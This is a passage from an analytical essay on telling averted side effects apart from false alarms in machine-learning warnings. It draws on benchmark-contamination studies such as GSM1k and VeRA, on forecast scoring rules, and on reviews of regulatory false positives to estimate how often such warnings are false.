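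Citations in technical reports are weaker evidence of a team's reasons than they look, because staff usually write the report after they have built the model. A team may add a filter for one reason and a year later find a paper to cite for it. Collier notes a similar problem among scholars, who may exaggerate how well their findings fit earlier knowledge when writing up their work, which makes it hard to tell where they started.

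### Deduplication as a precaution with two motives

Deduplication is a difficult case because it reduces memorisation and also saves computing. A technical report that describes it, or code that performs it, is consistent with either motive. An investigator therefore has to look for choices that a team would make for only one of these reasons.

A team that is worried about leaked test questions has to compare its training data with the tests themselves, delete a question even if it occurs only once, and repeat the comparison whenever it adopts a new benchmark. Code that does this is good evidence that leaks were the concern, because deleting one short question saves almost no computing. A team that only wants to save computing will concentrate on text with many copies and stop when searching for more duplicates would use more computing than it saves.

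Even then, the concern may not have come from a published warning. Textbooks had long told researchers to keep test data out of training, and a competent engineer could work out the danger on their own. To establish that T(0) = 0, an investigator would need more specific evidence, such as a record showing that the team planned to train without the filter and changed the plan after discussing a particular paper.

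Staff may also truthfully say that they deduplicated the data both to save computing and because of the warning. Internal cost estimates can then be more useful than the statement. If deduplication cost $50,000 and the team expected it to save $300,000 of computing, they would probably have done it without any warning. If it cost $500,000, the expected savings alone would not explain the decision, and the warning would be a more plausible cause.

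### Leaked test questions and GSM1k

*Benchmark contamination* occurs when test questions leak into the training data. One of the best-known studies of it concerned GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested language models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. People wrote the new problems without help from a language model, and the researchers initially kept them private.

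As with the new test sets for ImageNet, the comparison is useful only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. To check this, the researchers showed 19 people sets of five problems and asked them to pick out the one from GSM1k. They picked correctly 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also timed 14 people, who solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

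Some newer models were up to 8 per cent less accurate on the new problems than on GSM8K, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did better on the old ones. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. These models could still reason to some extent. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6 per cent, for example, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

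The strongest models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no gap. Zhang, Da and colleagues considered two explanations. The leading developers may have been more careful about *decontamination*, which means removing test questions from their training data, commonly by deleting any text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark. Or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve the new problems just as well, even if they had seen the old ones.

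If decontamination kept the scores accurate, it averted the side effect. If the models would have scored just as well on new problems after training on leaked ones, the side effect would not have occurred even without decontamination (Y(0) = 0), and the warning was a false alarm for those models on that benchmark. A model's ability also limits how much a leak can raise its score. A model that can solve 95 per cent of the problems unaided can gain at most 5 percentage points from memorised answers, while one that can solve 60 per cent could gain up to 40.

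Zhang, Da and colleagues leaned towards ability as the explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for its largest model alone. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about how Mistral prepared its data. The company might, for example, have introduced a better filter between models.

### An audit of 30 models

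Records of the training data could settle such questions, but most developers had not published them. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the leading model of each of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. A model passed if its training data were public, or if the developer had reported how much of each test appeared in the training data and clearly described how it measured this.

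Only 9 of the 30 passed. Four had public training data and five had published an analysis. Three of the nine developers supplied the necessary information only after the researchers contacted them.

The audit found that outsiders had adequate records for GPT-4, but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also found no analysis for the leading models from Mistral or Microsoft, the maker of Phi. The argument about Mistral Large depends on a guess that nobody outside Mistral could check.

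Passing the audit didn't mean that the developer's analysis was right, because the audit did not grade the methods. OpenAI had reported no contamination in GPT-4's results on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Others then found that the model solved all 10 of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. The usual method of checking for contamination is to search for matching runs of words, which misses translations and paraphrases and flags harmless matches, such as stock phrases and quotations from the news. Developers' public reports often don't explain which data belong to which stage of training.

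Published overlap figures are therefore evidence that a developer looked for leaked questions, and weaker evidence that it removed them. The figures provide almost no evidence about T(0), because they don't show why the developer looked.

### Fresh versions of harder problems

The small gaps that the leading models showed on GSM8K did not extend to harder tests. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for 16 models on fresh versions of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary school students.

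A language model turned each problem into a small program that could generate new versions of it. If Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, for example, the program would choose new names and numbers and calculate the answer by the same subtraction. Each program had to produce the known answer when given the original numbers. Experts then solved 220 of the competition-level problems without seeing the code, and accepted all of them.

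The researchers used two other benchmarks as controls. GSM8K is even more widely available than the AIME but easy for current models. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as the AIME but much less widely used. Each model answered every problem five times.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy on original problems | Average accuracy on fresh versions | Change in points | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
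| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |

Accuracy fell clearly only on problems that were both hard and widely available. The drop on AIME 2024 was about 13 points larger than the small drop on Beyond-AIME. In one example, a model that had solved a problem about a square grid applied a feature of that solution to a version of the problem where that feature no longer held.

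Familiarity with the original AIME problems explains the results better than difficulty does. The new numbers may have made the problems harder, since people who write competition problems often choose numbers that work out neatly. But the researchers changed both years' problems by similar amounts, and the drop was twice as large for the older problems, which had been available for longer. The pattern was much the same when two other language models wrote the fresh versions. The comparison between years is imperfect because each year has only 30 problems and they may differ in other ways.

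The inflation also changed the models' ranking. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. Someone who chose a model by its score on the original problems could easily have chosen the wrong one.

These results also make the ability explanation for GSM8K more plausible. GSM8K was the most widely available of the four benchmarks, but familiarity with it did not raise the average score of models that could already solve about 95 per cent of its problems. The same models did benefit from familiarity with the AIME, which counts against the idea that leading developers generally keep test questions out of their data. Developers could still have kept GSM8K out, because they could have filtered out an old benchmark and missed a newer one, and most of these models were newer than those in the 2024 study.

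For AIME 2024, the best conclusion is that all 16 models had the side effect the warning described. Any precautions the developers took did not prevent it, though it might have been worse without them. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the original problems were in the training data, because only the developers could confirm that. They propose a further test in which researchers write new versions of two sets of problems, an old set and one published after all the models' training data ended. If familiarity is the cause, accuracy should drop from the original problems to the new versions only for the old set.

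### Excuses for failed predictions

When records are missing, investigators have to ask the people involved. Their answers are subject to *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe wrongly that they had predicted it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts and then studied how they explained their failures. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that experts commonly said a failed prediction had been a near miss and should not count against them. Almost none of them offered the same excuse for other people who had predicted an event that did not happen. Experts also said that they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry. Some who had at first been confident in their own forecasts ended up sounding like radical sceptics about forecasting.

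The worst forecasters Tetlock studied tended to be "hedgehogs", experts who explain most events by one big idea. He tested their excuses by adjusting the scoring in several ways to allow for them, but none of the adjustments closed the gap between the hedgehogs and the better forecasters.

A researcher whose predicted side effect did not appear can make the same kind of excuse by saying that it was narrowly averted and that the warning was still worthwhile. This claim is sometimes true, and others can test it. Some developer must have taken a precaution before the outcome was known, and comparable models without that precaution should show the side effect. If the researcher can't name the precaution, readers have little reason to accept the claim.

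The claim that a warning was hype can be equally self-serving. Developers who skipped a precaution would like to believe it was unnecessary, as would a company that wants to stop paying for a filter. Critics who dismissed the warning in public have their reputations to protect. Hindsight bias also helps them, since people who were unsure about the danger may later remember having known it wasn't real. This claim can be checked too, because if it is true, models without the precaution should not have the side effect.

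Tetlock's finding about near misses suggests asking whether people apply their explanation consistently. A researcher who says that developers averted the side effect he or she warned about should accept the same explanation for a rival's warning with similar evidence. Testimony also deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when an engineer who built a filter says it turned out to be useless.

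### Predicting what closed records will show

Investigators can fool themselves as well, by deciding what a document proves only after they have read it. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, recommend that historians write down what they expect unseen records to contain, how confident they are and why. They call such a prediction a *retrodiction*.

One example is Britain's First World War debts to the United States. At least one historian had concluded that the new relationship between Churchill and Roosevelt effectively ended the matter in 1940. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades. The historian had in effect predicted what the archives would show, but an explicit prediction would have been easier to test.

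Someone investigating a developer could do the same before reading its internal messages. The investigator might write down a 70 per cent chance that the messages mention the warning in the month before the code changed if the warning led to the filter, and a 5 per cent chance if it did not. Setting these figures in advance would prevent the investigator from treating weak evidence as conclusive. A researcher who thinks the side effect was averted and a critic who thinks it was hype could also agree beforehand on which records would settle the question. Gill and colleagues recommend this kind of collaboration between opponents.

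Checking a prediction against records works only if the records exist and somebody eventually opens them. Britain's National Archives release many government documents after twenty years, so historians know roughly when they can check. AI companies have no comparable schedule, and their staff may settle a question in conversation without writing down the reason.

### What a warning should state beforehand

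Researchers can avoid many of these disputes by stating in the warning how others should judge it. A warning about the AIME, for example, could have specified:

- the practice, such as training on web text that includes the competition's problems and solutions
- the size of the effect, such as accuracy at least 5 points higher on the published problems than on fresh versions
- the date, such as models released within two years of the competition
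- the precaution that would cancel the effect, such as removing exact and reworded copies of the problems from every stage of training
- a forecast for each case, such as an 80 per cent chance of the effect without the precaution and a 10 per cent chance with it.

If a prediction states how large the gap should be, the researcher cannot count half a point as a success, and a critic cannot dismiss 10 points as trivial. A stated date rules out the reply that the side effect is still to come. Naming the precaution prevents anyone from later crediting whichever change the developer happened to make.

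The two forecasts also show how strongly the researcher thinks a quiet outcome would support the claim that developers averted the effect. By the formula for the probability of necessity, forecasts of 80 per cent without the precaution and 10 per cent with it imply that between 78 and 89 per cent of the quiet models with the precaution would have shown the effect without it. With forecasts of 15 and 10 per cent, the range would be 6 to 17 per cent, so most of the quiet models would have been quiet without the precaution too.

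Climate scientists already judge old projections in this way. In 1988, James Hansen published projections of global warming under three emissions scenarios. According to RealClimate (2018), two of the scenarios assumed too much growth in CFCs, industrial gases that warm the planet and damage the ozone layer. Hansen's team had designed the scenarios before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs. The treaty was meant to protect the ozone layer, but it also averted some warming.

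A fair test of the climate models has to separate their physics from their assumptions about emissions. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, did this by comparing the warming with the change in *forcing*, meaning outside influences on the planet's energy balance, such as greenhouse gases. Suppose a model predicted 1 °C of warming from a certain increase in forcing, but forcing rose only three quarters as much. Warming of 0.75 °C would then support the model, although its prediction was too high. With this correction, they found that 14 of 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007 were consistent with the observed warming.

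This correction works because warming is roughly proportional to forcing. Researchers have no such simple rule for most side effects in machine learning, so they can't easily calculate what a forecast would have been under conditions nobody specified.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub did specify conditions in advance. Several teams projected infections, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead, usually under four scenarios that combined two uncertain factors, such as vaccination rates and the properties of a new variant. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, compared 14 rounds of these projections with what happened. They left out the weeks after an unexpected variant took over and, for the remaining weeks, kept only the scenarios closest to reality. This left 31 per cent of the combinations of scenario and week.

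For that share, the assumptions were roughly right, so the researchers could judge the models themselves. The projected ranges were still too narrow. The combined projections' 95 per cent ranges contained the true number of cases only 79 per cent of the time, and the typical individual model's ranges did so 40 per cent of the time.

The evaluation also shows two ways a conditional forecast can become impossible to judge. Unexpected variants invalidated the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds, after an average of 22 weeks. A new training method could likewise invalidate the assumptions behind a warning about language models, which is a reason to choose an early date. In three of the 14 rounds, Howerton and colleagues could not assess the assumptions about measures such as social distancing. Similarly, if a developer doesn't disclose whether it filtered its data, outsiders can't tell which of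 the two forecasts to score.

### Why ordinary scores can reward exaggeration

A single forecast that influences behaviour may have no correct value. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show this with a COVID-19 example that also applies to leaked questions. Suppose developers filter their data whenever a forecaster puts the chance of inflated scores above 50 per cent, and scores are always inflated without the filter and never with it. Any forecast above 50 per cent is wrong because developers then filter and the true chance is zero, while any other forecast is wrong because they don't filter and the true chance is 100 per cent.

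The forecaster can solve this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, a 100 per cent chance without the filter and a zero per cent chance with it. Both are correct whatever the developers do. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, correct conditional forecasts are guaranteed to exist only if the forecast has no connection with the outcome once the condition is fixed. That requirement would not be met if, for example, the warning also led developers to train on different data. The forecaster would then have to include that change in the conditions.

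But only one of the two conditions occurs for each model. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right for the conditions that can occur after the forecast, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for those that can't. If developers always filter after a warning, they can test the forecast for models with the filter but never the forecast for models without it.

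This makes it hard to reward honest forecasts. The usual method is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80 per cent, a forecast of 80 per cent has an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 60 per cent.

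Boeken and colleagues prove that such rules generally stop working when the forecast affects the outcome, even if the forecasts are conditional. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of inflated scores at 50 per cent without a filter and 5 per cent with one, and the developer will pay for the filter only if the first forecast is above 60 per cent. If the forecaster honestly says 50 per cent, the developer does not filter, and the average penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster says 90 per cent instead, the developer filters. Only the 5 per cent forecast is then scored, with an average penalty of about 0.05. The exaggeration lowers the forecaster's penalty, and if no inflated scores appear, the outcome looks like an averted side effect.

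One remedy is to leave part of the decision to chance. The developer chooses the option that looks worse with a probability of 1 in 10, and divides each penalty by the probability of choosing the option that produced it. Both forecasts then count equally on average. The honest forecaster has an average total penalty of about 0.30 and the exaggerating one about 0.46. But as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse from the forecasts. A developer could accept this with small models, much as it could leave a filter out of a few runs as a holdout, but hardly with its largest one.

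That paper proposes scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's consequences, so that the decision-maker can always choose the option that looks best. For example, a forecaster might predict how many AIME problems a search will find in newly collected, unfiltered web text. The developer can count the problems whether or not it later filters them out, but the count is only a rough guide to how much leaving them in would have inflated AIME scores.

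Forecasters may also have a stake in the decision. A researcher who sells filtering software gains if developers filter, and a developer's staff may gain if the developer doesn't. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules meant to keep such experts truthful. An ordinary accuracy score won't do this if an expert gains more from swaying the decision than they lose from a bad score.

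## Evidence from reviews of many warnings, and how to count false alarms

Developers often have to respond to a new warning before anyone has trained a model without the precaution or examined a company's records. They can start with the *false-alarm base rate*, the share of past warnings that were false alarms. If it were 75 per cent, and developers knew nothing else about the new warning, they could give it a 25 per cent chance of being well founded. To calculate the rate, researchers must collect many warnings and judge whether each was a false alarm. The fullest review of this kind comes from environmental and health regulation.

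### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies about hazards that governments had ignored despite early warnings. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, precautions against a danger that did not exist, but received no suitable ones. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter in the agency's second volume, reports a systematic search for such cases. It builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

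The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called false positives. They accepted a case as a genuine *regulatory false positive* only if it met two conditions:

1. Authorities suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label.
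2. Later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk.

They borrowed the term "high confidence" from climate science, where it means 67 to 95 per cent. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at reviews by national agencies. They used individual studies only if there were no such reviews. If the reviews disagreed, they usually rejected the claim that the case was a false positive.

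The second condition concerns the activity itself, regardless of what happened after regulators stepped in, so a ban that prevented harm would not count as a false positive just because no harm followed.

| Verdict | Cases | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | The activity was hazardous, and people or the environment were exposed to it |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The hazard or the exposure was uncertain, or experts disputed the evidence |
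| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm, but authorities took no measures |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one danger and overlooked another |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another |
| False positive | 4 | The case met both conditions |

Acid rain is one of the 28 real risks. In the 1980s scientists worried that pollution was making rain acidic enough to damage forests and lakes. Critics of regulation replied in two books published in 1994 and 1995 that acid rain posed little or no threat in America. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid had harmed some highly sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. It said the damage might spread to more forests if pollution did not fall.

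The programme's report shows that spruce and fir had already been damaged, so the warning was right about those forests. Whether pollution controls protected other forests depends on Y(0), the outcome without those controls, and "might spread" is too uncertain to establish it. Anyone who had predicted damage to most American forests could still have been wrong about the scale.

The four false positives were the US government's responses to swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. The evidence about Y(0) is unusually good for swine flu. In January 1976 a strain similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population, but suspended the programme after reports linked the vaccine to a rare neurological disease. By then about 40 million of 200 million Americans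 had received the vaccine. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter. Vaccinating a fifth of Americans could not have kept it out of other countries, so the programme is very unlikely to explain its absence.

Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats appears to be irrelevant to humans. Hansen and Tickner thought the label had been reasonable, because regulators could not have known this at the time. The corn blight returned in 1971, as the Department of Agriculture had predicted, but it did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. As a precaution, the department had arranged for more corn to be planted, which could make up for a lost harvest but could not stop the disease.

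### What four in 88 measures

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored, and that fear of false positives should not prevent justified precautions. By their standard, 4 of the 88 allegations of false alarm were right, which is less than 5 per cent. This is not the base rate of false alarms, because the researchers began with a list of alleged false alarms rather than all warnings. Suppose regulators acted on 400 warnings, of which 100 were false. If critics called 88 of the 400 false alarms and were right about only 4, the base rate would still be 25 per cent.

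The critics' list includes pesticides, the ozone layer and global warming, which suggests that they chose some cases because the regulations were expensive or politically important, even where the evidence of danger was strong. They might never have written about a minor rule that regulators quietly dropped after two years. Such selection weakens the argument that the rate among all warnings should be even lower than 5 per cent because critics would name the clearest false alarms first.

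The definition also excludes alarms that regulators ignored. Large studies found no link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, but Hansen and Tickner did not count that warning as a false positive because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine. Excluding it is sensible in a study of over-regulation, but a study of how often warnings are wrong would have to count it as a false alarm. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 undecided cases turned out to be false, false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, or 53 per cent of the list.

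Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to how the 2007 paper identified real risks. According to Cox, the paper treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and some disputed statistical associations as established causes. It also took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. Cox argued that such criteria could classify a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner accepted that others might classify some cases differently, but remained confident that genuine false positives were few.

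Critics of precaution classified the cases differently. Hansen and Tickner cite the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* for 28 of the 88 cases. They agreed with the review about two of the 28, saccharin and food irradiation, and classed six of the others as real risks.

One disputed case concerns nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form cancer-causing nitrosamines. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture reduced the permitted amount and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the reaction. After a year of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no confirmable levels of nitrosamines. The council called the fear of nitrites unfounded, while Hansen and Tickner called the response smart management. The measurements show that the precaution removed the nitrosamines, but they don't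 show how many cancers the nitrosamines would have caused.

A better way to estimate the base rate is to start from a list of warnings. Allan Mazur did this with 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42 per cent) were false. If the 31 were a random sample of such warnings, the overall share of false warnings could plausibly be from about 25 to 60 per cent.

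Mazur's verdicts also depend on judgement. He considered a 1959 warning about cranberries treated with a weedkiller that might cause cancer to be a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner thought the question was unresolved. They classed mercury in fish as a real risk, although they cite Mazur's book for the claim that it was a false alarm.

### The lack of a comparable review in machine learning

Nobody appears to have published a comparable review of warnings about side effects in machine learning. The nearest thing to one is the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It received more than 80 entries and gave awards for 11 tasks. Each of the 11 results suggested that still larger models would do even worse.

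*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest. Performance kept falling on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. If the last two groups count as false alarms, the rate is 7 out of 11, or 64 per cent.

In one task, the model has to treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1107 and answers 1. Wei and colleagues suggested that small models can do neither the intended task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and sufficiently large models learn to ignore it. They did not test this explanation, and even their largest model's performance had not recovered on this task.

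*Inverse Scaling* (2023) disputes how much the recoveries mean. On three of the six tasks, the largest model still did worse than small ones. If each warning was that large models would do worse than small ones, at most 4 of the 11 warnings (36 per cent) were false alarms.

Wei and colleagues also found that performance no longer fell steadily on any of the four remaining tasks when each prompt included one solved example. Someone who always tested models with solved examples might therefore have dismissed all the warnings, even though most users don't supply such examples. The contest chose tasks partly for how strongly performance declined, so they are not a representative sample of warnings.

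A wider review could start with *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which labels each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". Researchers could check what happened with the anticipated risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024) reproduces a later version of the list, in which the anticipated risks include targeted scams and damage to creative industries. Many of these risks result from how people use models, though, and would not count as side effects of a training practice.

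Registers of AI incidents cannot be used to calculate the false-alarm rate, because they are built from reports of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from an OECD monitor. A warning that was not followed by harm would not appear in such a collection, whether the warning was false or developers had prevented the harm.

People who issue warnings sometimes assess them too. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023) reports that many of the harms predicted in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an early critique of large language models, have occurred. DAIR is the research institute of one of the paper's co-authors. Its statement gives examples but does not assess every prediction, so it provides no rate either.

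### A worked count of 40 warnings

Suppose researchers have collected 40 warnings about model training. The predicted side effect appeared in 10 cases and did not appear in the other 30. Developers had taken a precaution in 18 of those 30 cases and had taken none in the remaining 12.

The simplest method counts every missing side effect as a false alarm, which gives a rate of 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. But only the 12 cases without a precaution are clearly false alarms. In the other 18, the precaution may have prevented the side effect. If it did so in all of them, the rate is 12 out of 40, or 30 per cent.

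Without further evidence, the researchers can conclude only that the rate lies between 30 and 75 per cent. Statisticians call such a quantity *partially identified*, meaning that the data narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

Suppose re-runs then show that the precautions averted the side effect in 10 of the 18 cases and made no difference in the other 8. That makes 20 false alarms, a rate of 50 per cent.

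| Treatment of the 18 cases with a precaution | False alarms | Warnings counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all 18 as false alarms | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| Count all 18 as averted | 12 | 40 | 30% |
| Count 10 as averted and 8 as false alarms | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Drop the 10 averted cases and count 8 as false alarms | 20 | 30 | 67% |

The re-runs showed that the 10 warnings in the averted cases were right. Dropping those cases, as in the last row, removes correct warnings from the total and keeps all the false ones, though it may seem cautious because nobody saw the side effect in them.

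Each case researchers resolve narrows the range by 2.5 percentage points, so resolving only some of them still helps. If they could re-run only 10 of the 18 and found 6 averted side effects and 4 false alarms, the rate would lie between 40 and 60 per cent.

They can also use probabilities. In the earlier example with 100 runs, between 26 and 32 per cent of the quiet runs with a precaution would have shown the side effect without it. If the same held for these 18 cases, about 5 or 6 of them would be averted side effects, and the expected base rate would be between 61 and 63 per cent. This estimate is only as reliable as the comparison between runs that produced the probabilities.

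The range of 30 to 75 per cent also assumes that someone checked properly for the side effect. If 3 of the 12 models trained without a precaution had the side effect but nobody noticed, only 9 cases would be clear false alarms, and the lower limit would fall to 22.5 per cent.

Official statistics on tornado warnings have a similar weakness. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, explain that a warning counts as a false alarm if no tornado occurred, if the US weather agency could not confirm whether one did, or if a tornado struck at a different place or time from the forecast. About 75 per cent of American tornado warnings are false alarms by this definition. *False alarms and close calls* argued that the usual measures misstate the number of actual false alarms because they include some undecided cases and near misses.

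### Two rates with similar names

The share of warnings that are false is easy to confuse with the share of harmless practices that somebody warns about. Meteorologists call the first the false alarm *ratio* and the second the false alarm *rate*, but they have sometimes mixed up the two terms. *False alarms and close calls* used "rate" for the ratio, and a *Corrigendum* (2009) on the terminology followed, titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?"

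The two can be very different. Suppose that developers use 425 practices, 25 of which would cause a side effect without a precaution, and that each of the 40 warnings is about a different one of the 425.

| | Side effect without a precaution | No side effect either way |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers warned | 20 | 20 |
| Researchers did not warn | 5 | 380 |

Half of the warnings were false, but researchers warned about only 20 of the 400 harmless practices, or 5 per cent. A critic could cite the first figure to argue that warnings are unreliable, while a defender could use the second to argue that researchers rarely warn about harmless practices. The first figure is the relevant one for judging a new warning, because the developer already knows that someone has issued it.

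It is also the only one that researchers are likely to be able to measure. Glahn (2005) points out that the corresponding table for tornadoes is incomplete, because nobody knows how many times forecasters correctly issued no warning. Similarly, nobody keeps a list of the harmless training practices that nobody warned about, and its length would depend on what counts as a practice. If every minor change of settings counted, there might be 4,000 harmless practices instead of 400, and the second figure would fall from 5 to 0.5 per cent.

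The share of warnings that are false can change even if researchers' judgement does not. In the table, researchers warned about 80 per cent of the harmful practices and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Suppose developers give up some of the harmful practices, so that only 10 remain alongside the 400 harmless ones. Researchers who are as accurate as before will issue 8 correct warnings and 20 false ones, and the share that are false will rise from 50 to 71 per cent. An old base rate may therefore be a poor guide to new warnings even if it was correct for the old ones.

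### Which warnings enter the count

Warnings that led to no precaution have outcomes that are easy to judge, so counting only these avoids the problem of averted side effects. However, their false alarm rate may differ from the rate for all warnings. Suppose that developers had taken no precaution in the 10 cases where the side effect appeared. There would then be 22 warnings without a precaution, of which 12, or 55 per cent, were false alarms. This is close to the true rate of 50 per cent only because the warnings that developers acted on were false almost as often as the others.

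If developers are good at recognising danger, they will act mainly on well-founded warnings. If 16 of the 18 precautions averted a side effect, the true false-alarm rate would be 14 out of 40, or 35 per cent, but the warnings without a precaution would still give 55 per cent. If developers instead act on whichever warnings get the most attention, and 16 of the 18 precautions were unnecessary, the true rate would be 70 per cent. We cannot tell from the 22 cases without a precaution which of the two rates is closer to the truth.

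Counting only the warnings that people remember causes a different bias. People may forget averted side effects, because nothing happened, and false alarms that nobody took seriously. If they remember all 10 warnings that came true, 2 of the 10 averted side effects and 8 of the 20 false alarms, they will put the false alarm rate at 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent. A critic who collects embarrassing predictions might remember 15 of the false alarms and 5 of the other warnings, and put the rate at 75 per cent.

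Mazur's cases suggest which kinds of selection matter. According to Resources, heavily promoted warnings were just as likely to be valid as those that received routine coverage, so choosing warnings by the amount of publicity might introduce little bias. However, all 31 had become public controversies, so they cannot show how often obscure warnings were right. The source mattered more, with warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proving true more often than those from a government official or a campaigning group. A list drawn from research papers could therefore have a lower rate of false alarms than one drawn from newspapers.

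The best protection is to choose the warnings before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every prediction of a side effect from certain conferences in certain years. The warnings also have to be old enough to judge. Mazur used cases a generation old because later knowledge had changed the verdict on many of them.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as one warning. They could count model collapse as one entry, or as eight if each definition gets its own. Five of the eight are undecided for language models, so the choice affects both the rate and the width of the range.

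### How a miscounted rate affects the next warning

It is unclear how much a record of false alarms changes people's behaviour. Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill more people than anywhere else in the country. On average, respondents estimated that 39 per cent of local tornado warnings were false alarms. The official figure for their counties averaged about 87 per cent, and people in counties with more false alarms did not give higher estimates. The official figure also did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or other protective action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had.

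Other studies found the opposite. Trainor et al. (2015) found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties where more warnings had been false. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes injured and killed more people in areas with more false alarms. That result is harder to dismiss because it is based on injuries and deaths rather than on respondents' memories of what they did.

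A miscount more directly affects a development team that calculates a base rate and uses it to decide on precautions. Suppose a data filter costs $120,000 and always works, and the side effect would cost $300,000. The team should buy the filter if the chance that the warning is well founded, multiplied by $300,000, is more than $120,000. With a false-alarm rate of 75 per cent, the expected loss without the filter is $75,000, so the team will skip it. With the correct rate of 50 per cent, the expected loss is $150,000, and the filter is worth buying. Dropping the averted cases gives a rate of 67 per cent and an expected loss of $100,000, so the team would again wrongly skip the filter.

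With the 18 cases unresolved, the rate could be from 30 to 75 per cent, so the expected loss is between $75,000 and $210,000. Whatever the true rate is, a filter is worth buying if it costs less than $75,000 and not worth buying if it costs more than $210,000. The team only needs to know how many side effects the earlier precautions averted if the price is between those amounts.

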